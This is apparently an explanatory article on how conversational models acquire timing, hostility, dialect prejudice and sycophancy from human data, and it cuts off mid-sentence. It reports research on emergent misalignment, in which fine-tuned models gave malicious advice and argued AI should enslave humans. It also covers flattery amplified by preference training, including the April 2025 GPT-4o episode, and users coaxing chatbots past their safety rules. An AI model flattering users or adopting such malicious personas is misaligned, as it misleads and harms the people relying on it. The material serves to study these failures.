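A model that imitates conversation learns the pace of the people it imitates, whether or not its users like it. Two strangers on the phone can talk quickly because someone who gets cut off can raise his voice, laugh and carry on. A man who stammers, or who is trying to remember the name of his medicine, may find it exhausting when an assistant replies that quickly.

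The right delay also depends on what the speaker wants. Shamsaie and Modarressi collected 9,728 moments, most of them from recorded conversations, and had people judge what the speaker was doing at each one. People replied within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, 12% of the time when the speaker had invited reflection, and 7% of the time after a rhetorical question. Moshi replied within a second at least 95% of the time in each situation.

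The best of the eleven systems in this study scored 0.47 for timing and related behaviour, and people scored 0.86. Phone calls can't fully explain the gap, since the systems had different training data. Developers also have a reason to make their models fast, because older tests reward speed. A version of Gemini that typically replied after 0.31 seconds came first on the older kind of test, and a version that took 0.74 seconds came seventh. On Shamsaie and Modarressi's test, the slower version did slightly better.

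### Getting a model to say "uh-huh"

Models can also be too quiet. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model designed to follow instructions such as "backchannel four times and interrupt once". The model consistently did both less often than instructed. The correlation between requested and actual numbers was 0.54 for backchannels and 0.25 for interruptions.

The team attributes this to the rarity of these events in the training data, which was synthetic speech averaging only 0.9 interruptions per conversation. The problem was also partly one of measurement. Even in the original dialogues, where the requested numbers were correct by definition, the software's event counts correlated with them at only 0.92 and 0.74.

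A low sampling temperature makes rare events even rarer. People start a backchannel in only about 1% of the short time steps such models use, and even at a good moment for one, silence may be more likely. Raising the temperature made F-Actor backchannel and interrupt more.

A more precise remedy is to decide about backchannels separately. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that uses the speech model's internal activity to estimate the chance that a backchannel should begin in the next time step. If this chance exceeds a threshold, the system makes the model start one, and the model generates the word. Developers can lower the threshold to get more backchannels. The researchers trained the network on Fisher calls, to which they had added more backchannels.

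They then asked twelve people to rate backchannels in 35 short clips of real conversations. Each clip came in three versions, and four people rated how appropriate the backchannel was in each version, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.34 for the real backchannels, 4.37 for the model's and 3.77 for real ones that the researchers had moved to random points. The difference between the ratings for the real backchannels and the model's was small enough to be chance.

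The result is good but limited. Backchannels placed at random still scored 3.77, so listeners evidently tolerate a badly timed "uh-huh". Each clip lasted 10 to 20 seconds and contained only one backchannel, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the model would become irritating over half an hour. It might, because it used "yeah" for about twice as large a share of its backchannels as people did.

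The change also made PersonaPlex, the larger of the two models that Züfle and colleagues modified, take over more often during pauses. At the setting meant to match the human rate of backchannels, it took over in 63% of recorded pauses, up from 44%. At the most talkative setting, it took over in 77%. F-Actor showed no such increase at the human-rate setting, and another team had used reward-based training to make PersonaPlex backchannel more while taking over in fewer pauses. A model can therefore learn to backchannel more without taking over more often, but imitating more phone calls may not be the way to teach it.

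### What two strangers can't teach

Phone calls between strangers are a reasonable model for someone's first conversation with a voice assistant. In both, the speakers don't know each other and can't see each other nod, so they depend on audible signs of attention. The calls are a less useful model when the relationship, the number of people or the culture is different.

Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, studied gaps of more than two seconds. Between strangers, these gaps were signs of disconnection, and outside raters found them more awkward the longer they lasted. Friends had more of them, felt more connected during them and laughed more genuinely. A model trained only on conversations between strangers may not learn that a long silence can be companionable, and may fill it too soon.

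Recordings of people in closer relationships do exist. Cieri and colleagues describe the calls in CALLHOME, an earlier collection, as "challengingly natural and intimate". But its few speakers and narrow vocabulary made it less useful for the speech recognition they had in mind.

No two people in Switchboard talk to each other more than once, so the recordings also can't show how people get used to each other. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested a related skill, adjusting to a speaker's habits. They gave models a profile of each speaker, including details such as how long he tends to pause, and then swapped it for the profile of someone with opposite habits. The models' timing hardly changed, although people's timing varied considerably with the speaker. The organisers of Switchboard also avoided personal topics, so the calls should contain few examples of how long to wait after someone says something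 like "My mother died in March".

In a group, a listener must also tell whether a remark is meant for them. Li and Chu's training calls had only two people, so whatever one caller said was normally meant for the other. In one test, users turned to speak to somebody else while the model was talking. Li and Chu's model responded as if it were being addressed in 40% of these cases, while Gemini Live kept talking in 99% of them. But Gemini Live also talked through 55% of genuine interruptions, so it may simply be hard to interrupt.

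The basic pattern of turn-taking seems to be shared across cultures, but its tempo varies. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, summarises earlier research on ten languages. Speakers of all ten generally avoided talking at once and kept gaps short, and the average gaps differed by about a quarter of a second. In Garrwa, about half of all silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds, and answers came on average 0.75 seconds after questions. That average is about 50% longer than the longest among the ten languages, though the studies used different methods.

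Even within English, the best system in Shamsaie and Modarressi's study scored 0.07 lower with Indian speakers than with North Americans, while people did about equally well with both. An assistant that replies after 0.4 seconds, as Chen and colleagues' model did with the Fisher corpus, would answer Garrwa speakers faster than they usually answer each other, and would probably start talking during many of their pauses.

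## Hostility and prejudice learned from online conversation

Models learn most of what they know about conversation from the web, where manners vary much more than in recorded phone calls. People paid to discuss a topic such as gardening with a stranger seldom insult each other, so a model probably learns little open hostility from recordings of those calls.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut about 100,000 sentences from English web pages in half and had five language models continue the first halves. Each model wrote 25 continuations per opening, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones.

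The 50% sounds worse than it is, because a model that writes something toxic in just under 3% of its attempts has an even chance of doing so at least once in 25. The team also picked the sentences so that half were toxic when read in full. At least a third of the harmless openings must therefore have come from toxic sentences, and a model that predicts text well should sometimes continue those openings with toxic text.

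Changing the training data gave clearer evidence. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, the share of harmless openings that led to something toxic fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. Banning a list of swearwords lowered it only from 48% to 43%.

In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for hateful and extremist content. The new model, GPT-4chan, wrote racist, sexist and homophobic posts in the board's style. Kilcher then let it post on /pol/ without disclosing that it was a bot, and most of the users who praised it or argued with it didn't know. Hugging Face, the site that offered the model for download, later blocked access to it, and more than 300 people signed a petition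 condemning the experiment.

GPT-4chan shows, unsurprisingly, that a model fine-tuned only on /pol/ will sound like /pol/. Developers are more likely to update a well-behaved assistant with a modest amount of fairly ordinary social media.

### Popular posts on Twitter

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested that situation with posts from Twitter (now X). "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people.

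The team selected two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public posts. The "junk" set contained posts of under 30 tokens that had each drawn more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that had drawn no reactions. Four small models already trained as assistants then learned to predict one set or the other. Afterwards, the team fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers so that it would follow instructions properly again.

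One of the tests that followed was a multiple-choice personality test called TRAIT, which gives scores from 0 to 100. These are the scores for psychopathy:

| Model | Before the posts | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Llama's score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 with the popular posts, but slightly more than half of that rise also occurred with the control posts, which were long and had no likes. The other three models scored only 0.8 to 7.8 points higher with the popular posts than with the control posts.

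The effect didn't grow steadily with the share of popular posts either. Llama scored 29.4 after training on an even mixture of popular and control posts, lower than after training on control posts alone, and 74.1 when popular posts made up 80% of the mixture.

Xing and colleagues also tried a second definition of junk, based on content. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out posts such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays, and used the posts it rated as high-quality for comparison. The results were too mixed to make a strong case against training on this kind of junk. Llama's psychopathy score was again higher after the junk than after the high-quality posts (46.1 against 25.8), but it was only 9.3 after a mixture containing 80% junk. The junk also left Llama slightly less narcissistic than the high-quality posts did, and noticeably more agreeable (82.0 against 70.6).

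The final fine-tuning can't explain Llama's rise by itself, because the team gave the same fine-tuning to the version that wasn't trained on posts. But if the popular posts moved Llama further from its original behavior, 5,000 fine-tuning examples would leave more of the damage in place, and the final score would reflect both the posts and the incomplete repair. Using 50,000 examples instead helped, but the model still scored about 17 points worse than the original on a test of harmful requests.

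This test, AdvBench, gives the model harmful instructions and scores how dangerous its answers are. It also offers a comparison that matters more for ordinary conversation than the contrast between viral and ignored posts, because the team ran it after training on a random sample of Twitter. Llama's risk score was:

- 61.4 with no further training on posts
- 68.0 after the long, ignored posts
- 75.2 after ordinary web pages
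- 83.1 after random posts
- 88.8 after the short, popular posts

Random posts were nearly as harmful as popular ones. Ordinary web pages produced about half of the full increase, so much of it seems to come from interrupting an assistant's training with any raw text. The popular posts weren't especially toxic. A classifier gave them an average toxicity of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for the control posts, though the gap in negative sentiment was larger (0.175 against 0.058).

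### What a multiple-choice test shows about conduct

TRAIT is a better test of psychopathy in a model than asking the model whether it is a psychopath. It expands statements from human personality questionnaires, such as "I am talkative", into thousands of concrete situations, and the model has to choose what to do in each. Xing and colleagues argue that these choices are more informative about a model than its description of itself, and note that rewording the questions changed the results little in experiments by TRAIT's own developers.

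A model that picks an unkind answer on a test does not necessarily treat people unkindly. Suppose a question describes a colleague crying after a bad review, and a model picks "Remind her that the figures speak for themselves." The same model might well respond to the colleague with sympathy in a chat, because chats and quizzes resemble different kinds of text. Psychologists have checked how well people's test answers predict their behaviour, but someone would have to check this again for a language model after each kind of training.

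The Qwen3 results are a reason for caution. Its psychopathy score fell from 21.5 to 0.8 after one set of Twitter posts and to 2.1 after the other, while its conscientiousness score rose from 53.1 to above 90 both times. The likelier explanation is that Qwen3 had handled the question format badly beforehand, not that the posts improved it. If the format alone can shift a score by 20 points, it may also account for some of Llama's rise.

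Another difficulty is that the posts also damaged the model's reasoning. When the team asked Llama to reason step by step through difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 77% to 57% after training on the popular posts, mostly because it skipped the reasoning and went straight to an answer. A model that does the same with questions about a crying colleague may give worse answers because it hasn't thought them through, which is a real fault in an assistant but different from malice.

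### Replies from models trained on Reddit

Researchers can test a model's conduct more directly by having it talk to someone rude. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes models that replied to 128 toxic messages to try to get the writers to behave better. None of the original model's replies crossed the threshold for toxicity, but some replies from versions fine-tuned on Reddit did. The researchers estimate that the Reddit data multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7.

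The researchers blame the Reddit data for the toxic replies, because giving a model the earlier comments of the person it was answering didn't make things worse. The Reddit version wrote toxic replies 9.9% of the time without those comments and 7.6% of the time with them. This suggests that the models weren't simply matching the person's tone, whereas Grok did so in July 2025.

Part of the damage may not come from hostility, though. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, fine-tuned one copy of the assistant Qwen2.5 14B on about 232,000 Reddit posts and another on the same number of posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents talk to each other. A classifier found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 Moltbook posts, or 0.03%.

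Reddit and Moltbook posts nevertheless did similar harm. On a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the original model got 37% of the questions right, the Reddit versions about 21%, and the Moltbook versions between 19% and 23%. Another model scored their answers to provocative questions, giving higher scores for better intentions. The original scored 93 out of 100, the Reddit versions between 75 and 92.5, and the Moltbook versions between 80 and 92.5. The margins of error reach 17 points, so these figures can't show which site is worse.

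Posters on Moltbook and Reddit usually aren't trying to answer a user's question carefully. An assistant that learns to write like a forum member, even a cheerful one, can lose some of the habits that made it useful. From Moltbook, it would mainly pick up enthusiasm and talk about cryptocurrency, while from Reddit it would also pick up many put-downs.

*@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's conversations on X, found that Grok's toxic replies were mostly obscene language and casual rudeness. Users could often get such replies by presenting abuse as a matter of style, but the study found no case of Grok complying with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions.

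### How a narrow lesson spreads

In the examples so far, models trained on rude text became rude, but training can also have effects that seem unrelated to its content. The best-known case appears in *Nature* (Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley, 2026). Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security hole. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious advice on subjects that had nothing to do with code, and argued that AI should enslave humans.

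This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment. It differs from removing a model's safeguards. Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but gave malicious answers on many other topics, while the compliant models did what users asked without becoming malicious in general.

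Other bad lessons have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user asked the version trained on car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

The idea that a model imitates a mixture of speakers helps to explain this. Suppose that a model's training so far implies that the assistant is almost certainly a helper, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a saboteur. When a user asks for working code, a saboteur writes insecure code 90% of the time and a helper 1% of the time. After $n$ examples of insecure code, the odds are

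$$\frac{p(\text{saboteur})}{p(\text{helper})} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.01}\right)^{n}$$

After one example, the chance of a saboteur is still below 1%, but it rises to 45% after two and 99% after three. A saboteur would probably do more than write bad code, so the model's predictions about everything else change too.

If the users had asked for examples of insecure code to show to a class, a helper would also have written them 90% of the time, so the ratio in brackets would be 1 and the chance of a saboteur would stay at 1 in 10,000. In line with this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the general misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

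Training lowers the loss on the examples rather than literally calculating these odds, and making the assistant more like a saboteur lowers the loss on all 6,000 at once. A model can also learn to write insecure code while remaining decent in every other way. But *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than this narrow one. Experts surveyed before the original result came out failed to predict it.

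Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns, or features. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a feature they call the "toxic persona". In text of the kind used for pretraining, this feature was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned, fine-tuned versions behave better. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

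The persona seems to be necessary for the general effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but 0% when the researchers blocked the directions in the model's activity that correspond to the persona. Adding those directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

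Even a partly bad dataset can have this effect. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were bad. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before the model's answers showed any problem, so developers could use it as an early warning.

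Training a misaligned model on good examples may not fully repair it. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code made OpenAI's misaligned model behave normally again on nearly all the test questions, and correct health advice worked almost as well. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on harmless data passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Diluting the bad data had the same result, as did inoculation prompting, the method that made models less abusive after training on toxic Reddit arguments. A model trained on such arguments might therefore be friendly in every test but turn hostile when a conversation resembles one.

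### Whether people's own words can have this effect

Language models wrote almost all of the bad examples in this research, because researchers can use them to generate 6,000 pieces of subtly wrong car advice in an afternoon. This matters because the effect might not occur with text that people wrote.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that made four open models misaligned. Strengthening one of these in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any harmful fine-tuning had. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most. They found fictional villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse and a lot of sarcasm. Many of the documents were blog and opinion posts about politics or descriptions of characters on fan sites.

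However, fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably produce misaligned models. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. The rate reached 10.4% after fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration, and the model's answers remained mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in the same model, so the subject matter contributed.

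Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or something about the way language models write made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant rather than creating a new one. If so, a villain's monologue on a fan site adds a villain to the characters a model can write, and training on assistant replies in a villain's voice teaches it that the assistant is that character.

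OpenAI's own tests with human writing support the same conclusion. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to mathematics problems, insecure code from real projects and other flawed material that people had written. After excluding models that had become incoherent, it found that less than 1% of answers were misaligned and that the toxic-persona feature was hardly active. Some answers were still odd. One model, fine-tuned on good Python functions, advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning.

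None of that material was abusive conversation, so the question isn't settled. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a closer case, in which fine-tuning a model on profanity also changed its behaviour broadly but brought out a different character than insecure code does. That difference makes sense if training on each kind of data makes the model act like the sort of person who would write it, since many people who swear would never sabotage software.

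On present evidence, online hostility probably does most of its harm in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate unpleasant characters that later training can bring out by accident. Fine-tuning on a few thousand insulting comments may make a model ruder, as the Reddit experiments found, without making it broadly malicious.

### How associations become prejudice

Prejudice is harder to spot than hostility because it doesn't need rude words. A person's grammar and spelling alone can change what a model predicts about them. Suppose novelists tend to give a certain dialect to comic or criminal characters, and forum users imitate it when they make fun of people. A model trained on this writing will learn that words such as "lazy" or "stupid" are more likely to follow the dialect, even if no writer has stated that people who speak this way are lazy. If an employer later asks the model for its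 opinion of an applicant who writes in the dialect, that opinion will reflect the same association.

In a study that Nature published in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues measured this for African American English, the dialect of many Black Americans. They adapted a method from the study of accents, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and say what they think of the speakers. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, in some cases with the same meaning, and had them complete sentences such as "A person who says this is". For a word $w$, the bias over $n$ matched pairs is the average

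$$q(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(w \mid a_i)}{p(w \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the African American version of a text and $s_i$ the standard one. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after the first and 0.002 after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference.

The models associated the African American texts with more negative words, such as "dirty" and "lazy". The bias extended to judgments about jobs and crimes. Larger models were no less biased, and training on human feedback didn't remove the bias.

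*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race openly, but negative ones in response to dialect alone. This gap between overt and covert bias was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had learned from human feedback. A plausible reason is that raters notice an insult to a racial group and mark it down, but are much less likely to notice when a model judges someone slightly less favourably for writing "he be working", especially if each rater sees only one reply.

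Another likely cause is that speakers of the dialect wrote very little of the training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it. A model therefore learns about these speakers largely from what others write about them and from others' often unflattering imitations of them.

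### Newer tests of dialect prejudice

More recent models still have the problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) on 2,019 real tweets in African American English and on paid workers' translations of them into Standard American English. The models rated each version from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness, aggression and laziness.

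The models generally rated the African American versions as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive. The differences grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet side by side. This is worrying because employers and moderators often want that kind of comparison. A firm that uses a model to shortlist applicants, for example, cares more about how their letters rank than about the score each letter would get alone.

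Naming the dialects in the prompt made the bias worse, which contradicts the earlier finding that models show less bias when a prompt is explicit. The two studies named different things, which may explain the conflict. Hofmann's prompts mentioned race, and models have had plenty of training not to insult a race. A label such as "African-American Vernacular English" may be more likely to lead them to judge somebody's grammar.

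The comparison may also be flawed. The African American English versions were quickly written tweets, while the standard versions were paid translations. If the translations were tidier, a model could rate them as more articulate without any prejudice against the dialect. Untidiness would not so easily explain why the originals seemed more aggressive. Adding casual tweets in Standard American English would help separate the effect of prejudice from that of untidy writing.

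Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the differences on several traits when a model rated the tweets separately, but not reliably when it compared them side by side. A developer who tested the corrected model only one tweet at a time could therefore miss bias that remains when a company uses it to rank people.

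The problem extends beyond English and race. Kondapally's team cites work by Bui and colleagues, who found that models judged writers of some German dialects more negatively than writers of Standard German. Such judgments are easy to overlook. Users complained when the chatbot Iruda called lesbians disgusting, but someone who loses a job interview because a model judged her letter a little unsophisticated won't know to complain.

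### Whose manners become the default

The choice of sources also affects which customs a model treats as normal. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of English web text, and other developers built an open copy of that collection by gathering pages that Reddit users had linked to. Reddit users' choices therefore shaped what the text included about weddings, funerals and table manners. Gehman and colleagues found that the collections included many news articles that members of since-banned forums had shared.

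As a simplified example, suppose that 80% of the relevant text comes from countries where a guest who says "No, thank you" to more food means it. The other 20% comes from places where a polite guest refuses at first and expects the host to insist. A user asks what to do when a guest refuses a second helping, without saying where she lives. A model that matches these proportions will tell her to drop the subject 80% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it will do so 94% of the time, and only 6% of its answers will reflect the other custom.

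If the user mentions that she is cooking for her Iranian in-laws, the model can do much better, provided enough people have written about Iranian hospitality in a language it handles well. But she has to mention it, while American users rarely have to explain that they are American.

Models predict impressively well what people consider appropriate on a bus or in church, but we can't judge from this how serious the problem is, because everyone who supplied the ratings lived in the United States. A model could match those ratings closely either because it understands how norms depend on place or because it assumes everyone shares American norms. Asking the same 555 questions in Lagos, Jakarta and Lima, in the local languages, would distinguish between these explanations.

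The dialect research gives some reason to expect the second. The models in those experiments recognized African American English and associated it with a kind of person, but they treated standard English as the better way to write. A model could similarly know that Iranians offer food several times and still describe the custom as a curious exception. Its advice would be courteous and sensible by the standards of the people who wrote most of the training text, so the user might follow it and realize something was wrong only when she saw her mother-in-law's reaction.

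## Learning from people's approval, and the flattery it produces

The cook can at least learn from her mother-in-law's reaction. A language model gets similar feedback only in preference training, through people's approval of its replies.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers collect approval by paying people to rate replies or pick the better of two. They also collect it from forum upvotes, from chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and from comments users make unprompted in their next message, such as "that's wrong" or "shorter, please."

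Even getting an answer can serve as a signal, though a risky one. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online, to train classifiers that predicted how a user would react to a reply. The chatbot then drafted 20 replies at a time, and the researchers kept the one with the best predicted reaction.

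The results depended on which reaction Pang and colleagues chose. Picking the reply most likely to get any answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Picking the reply most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words lowered these shares to 8.5% and 6%. The researchers suspect the first method provoked people into responding one more time.

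### How a narrow majority can favour flattery

Whatever its source, developers often turn approval into pairs, with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a less popular reply $y^-$ to the same conversation $x$. A common method called direct preference optimisation trains the model on such pairs with this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

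Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other reply, compared with the frozen copy. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the copy.

Suppose a man asks a model to assess his plan to open a café that can't cover its rent. Before preference training, 90% of the model's replies are warnings about the rent and 10% are praise for his courage. Raters then compare the two kinds of reply, and six out of ten prefer the praise.

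The average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ gives 0.6 for the praise, which happens when $\beta$ times the bracket equals log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the bracket must be 4.05, which multiplies the odds of praise by about 58, from 1:9 to about 6.4:1. The model then praises the plan about 86% of the time. If $\beta$ were 1, it would do so only 14% of the time.

If a man asks ten advisers about opening a café and six of them flatter him, a model that imitated those advisers would flatter him 60% of the time. If six of ten raters prefer the flattering answer, preference training can make the model flatter him much more often than that. Real training covers many other messages and usually stops before the effect is complete, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The loss doesn't account for why the raters preferred the praise, and most of them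 may never have opened a café.

### The case for learning from users' remarks

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Meta, for models to learn from real chats. The paper's main argument is that users know what they wanted, whereas paid raters judge replies to messages that somebody else wrote.

They had GPT-4o sort the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

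The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in two ways:

- When a user had asked for a change, Llama rewrote the earlier reply accordingly. The rewrite became the preferred reply and the original the other half of the pair.
- For other requests, Llama wrote 64 replies. A reward model, which predicts people's judgments, scored them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and the best and worst replies formed a pair.

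An AI judge then compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using conversations from 100 WildChat users. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. In a smaller study, ten people judged 50 turns each and preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

But much of the gain didn't require users' comments. When Llama rewrote its replies without seeing the comments, the trained model still won 46.3% of the comparisons, so the comments account for only about six of the 20 points. Filtering mattered more. When the team kept low-quality rewrites in the data, the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

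Chatbot users also aren't a fair sample of people in conversation. Jin and colleagues found that, of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% preferred a casual, friendly one. Many people use ChatGPT for work, so their approval may teach a model how to behave at work rather than among friends.

### Feedback as a poor teacher

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled 109 conversations by hand from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. More than half of users' later turns contained feedback. In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn on did.

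The team then looked for feedback in many more conversations and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies wherever users had been dissatisfied. It trained two older open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these replies, and tested them on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, more detailed requests (WildBench). These are the scores for training on WildChat:

| Training | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
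|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Promoting praised replies, discouraging criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies written without the feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped with short questions but hurt with long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

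The software that looked for feedback may also have contributed to the problem. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. The models therefore learned partly from messages that the software had mistaken for complaints.

Praise was especially unreliable. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, so a developer who rewarded praised replies would help people who mislead a chatbot on purpose.

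The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since models learned little from unfiltered feedback in both. Jin's and Liu's teams also both found that training on pairs worked better than training only on the improved replies.

Neither team measured flattery, and complaints are unlikely to correct it. A request like "Could you label the y-axis?" is useful feedback because the user can see that the label is missing, but the man with the café plan has no reason to write "that's wrong" when a model praises his courage.

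### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI examined it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

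A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the honest reply scores $0.8 + 0.4w$ in total and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.9w$, so the flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.6. Starting from a weight of zero, two changes that each add 0.4 would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise the weight to 0.8 and make the model flatter people.

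OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small share of real users tried the model and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. That trial relied largely on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to the training, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that people enjoy.

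On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to testers' impressions.

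In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the right problem, because the café owner might well rate the praise very differently a year later. But a company would have to wait that long to find out, and by then he may not remember which chatbot encouraged him.

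OpenAI's account is the best available evidence that rewarding approval made a widely used model more sycophantic, but it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from the effects of other changes. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, which made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Comparing models' advice with people's

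To judge whether a model flatters too much, researchers need to know how people would answer the same question. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had human answers, mostly from Reddit and professional columnists. They had eight models answer them too, and GPT-4o checked every answer for four habits:

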